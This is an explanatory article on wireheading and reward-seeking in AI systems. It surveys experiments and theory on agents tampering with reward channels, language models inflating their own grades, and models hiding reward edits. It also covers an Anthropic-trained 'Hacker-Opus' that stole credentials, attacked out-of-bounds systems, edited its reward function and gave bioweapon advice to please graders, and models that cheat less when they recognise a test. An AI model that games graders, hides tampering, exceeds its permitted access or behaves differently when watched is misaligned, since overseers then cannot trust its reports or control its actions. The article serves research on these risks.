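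The first press is worthwhile because it brings the whole 0.75 at once, before discounting reduces its value. A second press just before the goal can recover what the agent has lost to its growing needs on the way. It also delays the task reward by a step, so it is worthwhile only if the needs grow fast enough. When the needs grew by 1/160 per step, the best of the solutions Metoyer compared had one press in 143 DoorKey layouts and two in the other 57. When they grew four times as fast, it had two presses in all 200.

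A reward maximiser in this world would therefore tamper with its reward channel once or twice and then do its task, because controlling the channel gives it too little reward to replace what it gets from the task.

### What the trained agents did instead

In replays of DoorKey, the trained agents earned a total of about 0.7, less than half of what was possible. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. Their choices were still close to random at the end of training. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the button on 14% of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on 6% to 27%, depending on the version of the experiment. Metoyer concluded that it was safer to say they had failed to learn the task than that they had learned to tamper.

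Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep its needs low and probably earn it most of the 0.75 before it had learned anything. Each press also brings relief immediately, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal. The algorithm may therefore have used its updates to adjust the timing of presses and learned little from the few times the agent reached the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. The agent reached the goal at least once on 79 of the 80 seeds, usually early in training. It later failed on 77 of those seeds, and had partly learned the task first on only 7 of the 77.

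The argument about reward maximisers does not cover this kind of wireheading, because these agents did not choose the actions with the most observed reward, and controlling the channel did not earn more reward than doing the task. A designer who checked only which policy earned the most reward would have approved the design and ended up with agents that kept their needs low and hardly ever learned the task.

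Metoyer also tried charging the agents for each press:

| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough because tampering gained the agent so little. On a smaller grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, pressing the button improved the total by only 0.012, and the best policy no longer included pressing it once the penalty exceeded 0.0114. The calculation left out the need for new views, so the true threshold was probably somewhat higher, though likely still well below 0.1.

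The penalty of 0.1 per press also removed the easy reward from random pressing. Agents with no penalty pressed about 39 times per episode. With a penalty of 0.01, that many presses would lose 0.39 and still leave a net gain from the 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, they would lose 3.9, so an agent had to give up most of its presses to avoid a large loss. Seven of the 20 agents with the 0.1 penalty still pressed at least once per episode on average. They solved the task, but learned more slowly than agents without the button. Metoyer had predicted that the 0.1 penalty would fail, with only 3 seeds solved.

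Some agents also exploited their needs when they had no reset action. In DoorKey, they picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This is reward gaming, since the agent exploits the rule for relief without tampering with the needs themselves. None of 20 agents did this when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew by 1/30. It was also a poor strategy, because the needs for new views and open doors kept growing in the meantime. In KeyCorridor, agents tried the same trick early in training, and nearly all of them gave it up.

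These results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, though this could matter a lot. The agents also saw only a small window of the grid, while the best policy was calculated assuming a full view. The gap between 2 and 71 seeds is too big to be chance, but another algorithm might not fail in the same way.

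### Language models that grade their own work

In the experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, seizing the reward channel was the best policy. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the accuracy of the summaries using a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

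Each model trained under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The second arrangement is an important comparison because language models may overrate their own work even when they gain nothing by it, so a high grade alone would not be evidence of wireheading. The models in the second and third arrangements got identical instructions and differed only in whether the grade counted.

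The researchers measured grade inflation by subtracting the average accuracy from the average grade, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect training. More than half of the inflation therefore occurred without any incentive, and using the grade as the reward added about 0.37. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the true score was the reward.

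Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so a model could grade a decent summary fairly and still appear to inflate the grade. This doesn't explain the difference between the two arrangements, since both used the same measure.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. The researchers suggest that the guaranteed reward from a high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. The limit on grades is a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference. A grade cannot exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.80 can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. A model that gave itself full marks on both tasks would therefore seem far more dishonest about the summaries.

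Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The researchers took this as a sign that wireheading and learning a task can go together, and that a capable model might treat them as two sources of reward. But the model's only reward was its grade, so a correct answer earned it no more than a wrong one. It may already have been able to do single-digit arithmetic, with nothing in the training to make it stop. Either way, a model can keep producing good work after taking over its reward, and someone who checked only the answers would not notice the takeover.

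The results fit the dominance lemma, under which an agent should always take the maximum reward when it can do so with certainty and without giving anything up. They are weaker evidence about how a model would come to wirehead in practice. The instructions asked these models for a grade every time, so they did not have to discover the channel. They only had to write a higher number, and training rewarded them whenever they happened to do so. The experiment also used small models and only 500 rounds of training.

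Ignoring the grades removed most of the incentive, but the researchers doubt that this would always be enough. A model that understood its situation might inflate the grade because it expected a good one to affect whether people trust or use it.

### Training on milder forms of cheating

A model may be more likely to tamper with its reward if training has already taught it to cheat in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of this. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then put the model in a setting it had not been trained in, where it had access to a version of its own training code, including the part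 that calculated its reward.

The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also hid the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been 3 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no cases would have been only about 5%, so the first model's earlier training almost certainly explains the difference.

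To reduce the tampering, the researchers then trained the model to stop flattering users. It tampered much less often after that, but still more often than the comparison model. They also added ordinary training in being helpful, honest and harmless to the series of tasks, but this did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

Anthropic made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper with their rewards in realistic conditions. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty on purpose, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space for its reasoning, yet it tampered in only 0.14% of trials. They did find that a model could go from flattery to reward tampering without any training on tampering.

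In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out another limit. The files that the model edited played no part in its actual training, so a successful edit did not change the reward that shaped its behaviour. Their own experiments concern the human judgements used to train a reward model, a channel that does shape a model's behaviour.

### Answers that shape the reward model

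To train a reward model, people compare sample answers that usually come from the model developers want to improve, so that model influences the data that later determines its reward. The comparisons record which answer was better but not why. If a model's best answers all share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

Hahm and colleagues built a model with this problem on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small language model, so that about half of its answers to certain prompts were good and mentioned the word "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. They then had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, asked GPT-4.1 to rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

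In 41% of the pairs, the better answer contained the word and the worse one did not. The reverse was true in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the version without the word 79% of the time when it compared answers with similar content. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

The reward model nevertheless learned to score answers higher when they contained the word. On pairs of new answers with similar content, it gave the versions with "AI" an average of 5.84 and the versions without it 5.23. Under the usual formula for converting rewards into choices, that difference of 0.61 predicts that a judge would choose the version with the word about 65% of the time. When Hahm and colleagues trained the original model with this reward, the share of its answers that contained the word rose from 19% to 100%. The quality of its answers also improved, so a developer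 who tracked only quality would have seen only an improvement.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other features, including sexist claims, praise for particular brands and expressions of a wish to keep existing. This time they used a simpler method, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. All nine features became more common as the number of answers increased. With 16 answers, the share containing "AI" rose from 11% to 33% even when answers containing it were only slightly better than the others, but it did not rise when the two kinds were equally good.

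Two further tests separate the ways the word could spread. In one, Hahm and colleagues used the tainted comparisons to train two different models whose good answers had no special connection with the word. The share of answers containing the word still rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The fault here was in the reward model, but the effect was much smaller than in the original experiment.

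The other test used reward models from outside developers, which had not been trained on the tainted comparisons and scored answers slightly lower for containing the word. They still picked answers with the word more and more often, because those answers were better. It is hard to call this tampering of any kind, since the reward channel was intact and gave higher scores to better work.

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the main experiment counts as tampering if the model broke a condition that the designers were relying on. Developers who collect comparisons expect, perhaps without thinking about it, that good answers will not all share the same irrelevant feature, and the model broke that condition. But it did not do so to get more reward, and the method does not require the model to be aware of training. Hahm and colleagues draw the same distinction, treating alignment tampering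 as separate from reward tampering because it reinforces an unwanted behaviour.

The fixes that limited the word's use also limited how much the answers improved. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model. By the fifth round the word was spreading much more slowly, but the answers were also improving more slowly. The team also tested three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist reward hacking. Two of them kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The third kind produced a model that won more than 90% of comparisons but used the word in every answer.

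The researchers created this strong link between quality and an unwanted feature themselves, and it remains an open question whether ordinary training ever produces one like it. However, a small amount of bad data may be enough. When the researchers mixed tainted pairs into an ordinary set of comparisons, the word spread about as much with 5% tainted pairs as it had with the original tainted data.

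### How often current models cheat

Companies and research groups now test many of the newest models for cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

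These rates measure cheating on tasks, not how often a model seizes the signal that trains it. The tests take place after training, so a model that fools a scorer gets a better test result but no reward that would change its future behaviour. Gray Swan calls the benchmark "Reward Hacking", a category that Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, but did not tamper with anything that measured its work.

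The rates have some bearing on wireheading. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that models often learn to cheat in training because they can earn reward by passing a check without doing the task. If so, a high rate suggests that a model's training rewarded some cheating, but it doesn't show whether the model took control of its reward channel or only exploited a weak check.

The figures also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety covered in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of any model at the time, but that rate was 11%, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported rates of about 30% for Opus 5.5 and about 10% for Fable 5.2 on a third benchmark,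 which was still in development.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. peralice took one task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. But if newer models often respond in this way, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test could be weak evidence of how they behave when they don't expect to be tested.

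## Whether training produces systems that pursue reward

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less on a task labelled as a benchmark, so its behaviour depended on how it interpreted its situation. This does not show that it pursues reward. The argument that an agent would seize its reward channel assumes that the agent maximises reward, but developers do not program that motive into a language model. They run an algorithm that uses rewards to adjust a policy, and the resulting policy may or may not choose actions in order to get reward.

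### Turner's objection

Alex Turner thought that training usually would not produce systems that pursue reward. His *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers more or less by definition. To qualify as one, an agent must earn a lot of reward and also reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

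Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes the learning algorithm to strengthen whatever produced that action, such as a routine that recognises rubbish in the middle of the camera's view and reaches for it, and none of these routines is about the button. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates and predict that pressing it would make the robot press it more often in future. But this gives the robot no reason to press the button unless it already cares about being updated. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would enjoy.

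There is also the matter of whether the robot would ever try the button. Turner's argument is about policy gradient methods, a family that includes the PPO algorithm in Metoyer's experiments. They adjust a policy according to the results of actions that the agent has actually taken. In the simplest case, the agent makes one decision and has a separate adjustable score for each action. The average push that training gives to the score of action a is then proportional to

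π(a) × (R(a) − R̄),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, R(a) is the reward for it, and R̄ is the agent's current average reward. Suppose binning rubbish earns 0.6 and pressing the button earns 1. If the robot presses the button half the time, its average is 0.8 and the push towards pressing is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it presses once in a million attempts, the push is 250,000 times weaker. Over 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it never presses the button at all, and then training cannot reinforce pressing, however large the reward would have been.

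Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the reward-maximising policy, but they assume that it explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once. A person whose brain met the theorems' conditions would be bound to travel across the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

The formula overstates how well exploration works as a safeguard, because it treats every action separately. In a neural network, reinforcing one action can make similar actions more likely, which is presumably how flattery led to reward tampering in Anthropic's 2024 experiment. Exploration also gives no protection when the reward channel is easy to reach, as Metoyer's reset button was.

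In that situation, Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand how pressing it would change the agent. He expects the agent to refuse to press it by then. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish can foresee that a few presses would make it care about the button instead, leaving the rubbish on the floor. He thinks people mostly avoid wireheading because they too already care about other things, such as their dogs.

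This part of the argument requires the robot to have a settled aim, and enough foresight to protect it, before it gets near the button. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that such a robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Its designers would then lose the reward channel even though the robot wasn't pursuing reward.

### What a planning agent learns to want

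Lack of exploration is a weaker safeguard when an agent can plan. Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. It cannot use the real reward function to evaluate an imagined plan. It only observes the rewards that arrive, so it has to rely on its learned value function when choosing.

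A separate routine updates this sense. When a reward is higher or lower than predicted, the routine raises or lowers the value of whatever the agent is thinking about. The system as a whole therefore tends towards higher reward, while the planner pursues whatever the routine has taught it to value. That could include the reward signal, if the agent has a concept of it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting nothing else. He thinks almost all people have only the weak kind, and he expects the same of these agents because credit for a surprising reward goes to many things at once.

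Whether an agent develops even the weak drive depends partly on what it learns first. Suppose a robot has learned to expect 10 points for a tidy shelf and gets 10, so the prediction error is 0. It then discovers that every tidy shelf also raises a number on a memory chip, and that this number predicts the reward equally well. The error is still 0, so the learning routine changes nothing and the robot finds the chip no more attractive than before. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and compares it to a child who loves sweets and later learns that they cause certain signals in the brain. Learning this does not make the child crave the signals. But if the robot once set the chip to 100 by accident, the error would be 90, and the routine could assign some of the credit to the chip.

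Timing matters too. If credit goes mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives a little too late to get much of it. A visible button has no such disadvantage. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that a planning agent would come to want its button pressed if three conditions held:

- The designers let it experience a few presses, since merely hearing about the button would have no more effect than hearing about a drug.
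- The agent could see each press just before the reward arrived.
- Its other drives, such as curiosity, were much weaker or switched off.

A few presses would be enough because a planner can work out how to get something it wants without practising every step. Someone who has had one excellent meal at a restaurant can work out how to book a table and which bus to take. Byrnes imagines giving such an agent $100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion and a year of checks finds no fraud. The agent might work very hard to earn the press until it found a way to seize the button or manipulate the person who controls it. Byrnes considers this a terrible plan, but analyses it because he expects people to be tempted by it.

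Strictly speaking, this agent wants button presses, not reward. If someone cut the wire behind the button, the agent might go on wanting presses until its value function updated. The difference hardly matters to the button's owner. Designers could remove the motive to wirehead by hiding the button, so that the agent associated the reward with its own work, such as sending a good email, but this would not make the agent safe. Byrnes expects such an agent to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gather power there.

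### How training could select for reward-seeking

Turner and Byrnes both describe agents that learn about their reward after they have begun to care about other things. Language models learn about reward before any reinforcement learning, because developers first train them on huge amounts of text, including text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would arrive too late to become a model's main aim. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts that a model may already be disposed to reason about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and that the training can then strengthen this reasoning. He also worries that models learn the stereotype of the clever AI that always chases reward, and act it out. He now considers reward maximisers more likely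 than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously.

Other researchers think training could produce systems that pursue reward, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, while a routine for spotting rubbish doesn't help in a coding exercise. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra describes an imaginary model called Alex that understands how its developers train it. Alex "plays the training game": it appears safe whenever people can check, and deceives them where their mistakes mean that deceiving them gets more reward. If the developers caught Alex trying to take control and gave it a large negative reward, it might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

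*Physics of RL* describes training as selection and calls reward-seeking "always behaviorally fit" under reinforcement learning. In a rough illustration with invented numbers, a model works out what the grader rewards and does that in 1% of its attempts, and pursues the intended aim in the other 99%. Both approaches earn 1 when the grader is accurate. In the 2% of tasks where the grader is wrong, the first still earns 1 and the second earns 0, so their average rewards are 1 and 0.98. If each round of training multiplies the odds between the two approaches by the ratio of their averages, reward-seeking grows from 1% of attempts to about 7% after 100 rounds and 81% after 300.

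With perfect graders, reward-seeking would stay at 1%. It is fit in the sense that it does at least as well as the alternatives, but training doesn't favor it where an honest approach does equally well. A model that guesses wrongly about its grader, or spends effort on guessing, could do worse. Real algorithms are also far messier than this rule. Still, the example shows why occasional grading flaws could matter a great deal over a long training run.

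In 2022, Turner answered the selection argument by pointing out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it, so if rubbish always lies in a blue room, training favours a robot that seeks blue walls just as much as one that seeks reward. The selection argument is therefore not enough by itself to establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Turner acknowledged at the time that varied training could favour reward-based reasoning, because every task would reinforce it, while only a few would reinforce each narrower habit. Specialists also disagree about the theory. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's view that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

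### Why good behaviour does not settle the matter

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sorts models by why they do well in training. An "episode" here is the period over which training pushes a model to earn reward.

| Kind of model | What it pursues |
| --- | --- |
| Training saint | The goal that the reward specifies |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Some part of the reward process, for its own sake, until the episode ends |
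| Schemer | High reward now, as a way of gaining power for goals beyond the episode |
| Misgeneralised model | Some other goal that happened to earn reward in training |

A developer who sees only good work cannot tell whether she has a training saint or a reward-seeker. If she wants honest reports and her grader rewards them, both systems write them. They get the same reward, so it provides no pressure to change one into the other. The usual remedy, adding examples where the two would behave differently, favors the reward-seeker, because they differ only where the grader departs from what the developer wants, and there the reward-seeker gets the higher reward.

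A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it pursues reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied unreleased versions of OpenAI's model o3 and found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests aimed at this behaviour. Turner warns that a phrase such as "to get higher reward" could be a loose way of saying "to do well", or an imitation of how AIs talk in the training text. Some models also consider the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

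Højmark and colleagues therefore define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

If researchers try to change those beliefs by simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may recognise the test. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, which makes a reward-seeker look like a model that doesn't seek reward.

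The researchers instead trained each model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treated a false claim as established fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what someone preferred or rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might otherwise have copied the example.

A belief about the grader can also change what a model believes about everybody else. If it learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, it might conclude that users like them too, and use them in order to please users. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues gave every model two claims that conflicted. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a feature f and that another party wanted its opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference

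(rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite).

The difference is positive when the model follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the other party's. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that the researchers expected to matter little, fictional EU law. The features were three choices of coding style with no right answer: how to build a list, which quotation marks to use, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. When averaging over many tests, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

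They checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party every time. In the other three sets of tests, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers blame this on weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the method's absolute scores are less trustworthy than changes in them.

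For their main results, Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whoever was on the other side. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, how strongly the checkpoints sided with one over the other changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, they would probably have sided more strongly in those conflicts too. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tests and mixed on the other two.

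Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Here is how often each broke its promise:

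| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that obeyed leadership would have done the opposite and broken its promise more often in the second column. In both cases, the late checkpoint went against what it had learned about leadership. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so most of the change came from the copy that believed honesty would be rewarded. Reward-seeking made that copy more honest, but only for as long as it held that belief. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where a model could get out of trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

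They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack by editing the test files in coding tasks. In the list-building exercises, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

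Only one training run supports the finding that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of its tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work, so a result near zero for a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to instill the intended belief. Future models might also detect planted beliefs. None of this easily explains the jump from 16 points to 78 on the same test, although the published figures describe checkpoints that no customer used.

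### A model trained in flawed environments

Anthropic let a model cheat on a large scale and studied the result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what a normal training run might produce if Anthropic had put less work into preventing reward hacking.

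Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then went much further in simulated tests of its hacking skills. In one simulation, it stole login credentials, moved through a network of computers, and tried to fetch the answers from the AI-hosting site Hugging Face and to hijack the grader. In another, it was told that everything outside the exercise was off limits, but it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

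The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. Astral Codex Ten reports that it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. Anthropic could get it to do such things by adding a statement that its work would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. Qi and colleagues classify the model as what Carlsmith calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and one would expect this behaviour from such a system. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode.

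Other experiments have found that models trained on one kind of bad conduct can misbehave in unrelated situations, so it is unclear why the misbehaviour here stayed within graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that quick habits, such as a writing style, carry over from graded tasks to everyday use but long, calculated schemes do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that models treat people like graders with loose criteria, which a model can flatter but not hack. Neither idea has been tested directly.

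This confinement benefits someone who asks a chatbot for advice. It helps less when a company's coding agent works all day against automatic tests, because something like a grader is nearly always present. It also makes the problem hard to find. Qi and colleagues report that normal behavioural tests of alignment gave little sign of a problem in Hacker-Opus. Anthropic had the same difficulty with models it had not deliberately trained to cheat, and admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not detected the severe misalignment behind several real break-ins.

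### From following a grader to seizing the channel

A model can pursue reward without tampering with the reward channel. For example, it might use single quotation marks because the grader rewards them, or break a promise to pass the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how closely a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, and a model could score high on that measure without tampering with the grader. They mention seizing the reward process only as something an extreme reward-seeker might attempt.

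Hacker-Opus comes closer, since it attacked a grader and was willing to edit its reward function, but its motive is still ambiguous. A model might steal an answer key to get the reward signal or to pass the task by any means. Turner makes this distinction when he argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is a search for unintended solutions. He has published a prediction that would fail if a system trained in the ordinary way met two conditions. The system would have to act on the reward signal itself, and in varied settings it would have to choose, more than 70% of the time, a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. Repeatedly offering Hacker-Opus this choice would provide better evidence about wireheading than more examples of stolen answers.

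The two studies also leave open how far ahead a reward-seeker would plan. Højmark and colleagues' measure gives the same result for a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and for a schemer that only wants to avoid modification, although the schemer would stop cooperating once the grader had no power over it. The evidence from Hacker-Opus suggests the first kind of model, with a short planning horizon. Such a model resembles the short-sighted agent that would seize an unguarded channel without securing it.

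How far ahead a reward-seeker plans depends on its training. Carlsmith points out that the relevant episode is the period over which training actually pushes the model to plan, which may be longer than what developers call an episode. Training on short coding exercises gives a model little reason to look far ahead. If a company instead rewards an agent for the profit it makes over a year, a reward-seeker could gain reward for up to a year by controlling the reward channel and keeping people away from it.

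## How poor predictions make the problem worse

A company that rewards an agent for a year's profit has to guess how far ahead the agent will learn to plan. Armstrong would have counted a wrong guess as a "poor prediction", a category that covers every way in which people misjudge an AI and that he thought might need dividing up. For wireheading, three kinds of error matter:

- **Errors about possible actions:** the designer does not foresee something the system can do. The owner of the cleaning robot never thinks of a photograph over the lens.
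- **Errors about training:** she does not foresee what the system will learn to pursue. She expects it to care about tidy shelves, and it learns to care about the score.
- **Errors about the setting:** she does not foresee how its behaviour will differ between testing and use. It tidies during the trial run and covers the lens once she goes to work.

These errors matter because an indirect reward measures value only across the behaviour its designer had in mind. Suppose the owner checks her scoring program on 200 pictures of the room, all taken after somebody has moved things around in it, and agrees with the score on 198 of them. She can expect the program to be wrong about 1% of the time if the robot only moves things around, but she hasn't learned anything about how it would score a photograph taped to the camera lens.

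*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from work in which programs or simulated creatures evolve through random variation and selection. In the 1990s Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he selected them for their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Speed is a good measure of walking among creatures that walk, but his creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims knew what he wanted, but he had not foreseen that creatures could score well by falling.

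Neither an indirect reward nor a poor prediction of the system's behavior does much harm alone. An indirect reward is fairly safe while the system stays within the range where the designer checked the reward. A surprising action is fairly safe if the reward matches the designer's values everywhere and nothing can tamper with it, because a cleaning robot, for example, could then earn a high reward only by cleaning the room, even if it did so in a surprising way.

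### Four combinations of values and predictions

Suppose again that the robot is a reward maximiser and can reach its camera. Over an hour, it would earn 591 from the photograph and 460 from honest cleaning. The owner may or may not know exactly what she values in a room, and she may or may not be able to predict what the robot will do:

| | Good predictions | Poor predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
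| **Known values** | No seizure: she foresees the photograph and moves the camera out of reach, or never switches the robot on | Seizure can occur: the program scores rooms exactly as she would, and the robot covers the lens |
| **Unknown values** | No seizure of the equipment, though she may accept a result that she later regrets | Seizure can occur, and she may take longer to notice it |

Cohen's magic box, whose number is exactly right, illustrates the combination of known values and poor predictions.

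An owner who doesn't know her own values can make up for some of that ignorance with good predictions. She cannot write down what makes a room good to live in, but she can look at a forecast of the room and decide whether she likes it. Forecasts help her less if she supplies the rewards herself and the robot can change her tastes, because she might foresee every change and still not know which ones would corrupt her judgement.

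A robot seizes the equipment only when predictions are poor, and it can do so whether or not its owner knows her values. If Armstrong meant that wireheading requires both failings, the robot with the perfect scoring program is a counterexample. If he meant that both contribute, the comparison supports him, although ignorance of values contributes less directly, by giving the owner another reason to use an indirect reward and making a bad result harder to recognise.

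Poor predictions do not guarantee that the robot will seize its reward channel. The robot may never discover the camera, or training may not have made it a reward maximiser. The owner might also put the camera behind locked glass as a general precaution. Good predictions help only if the designer acts on them. If she foresees that every robot she knows how to build would seize its channel, she can prevent this by not building one.

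### Why search magnifies small errors

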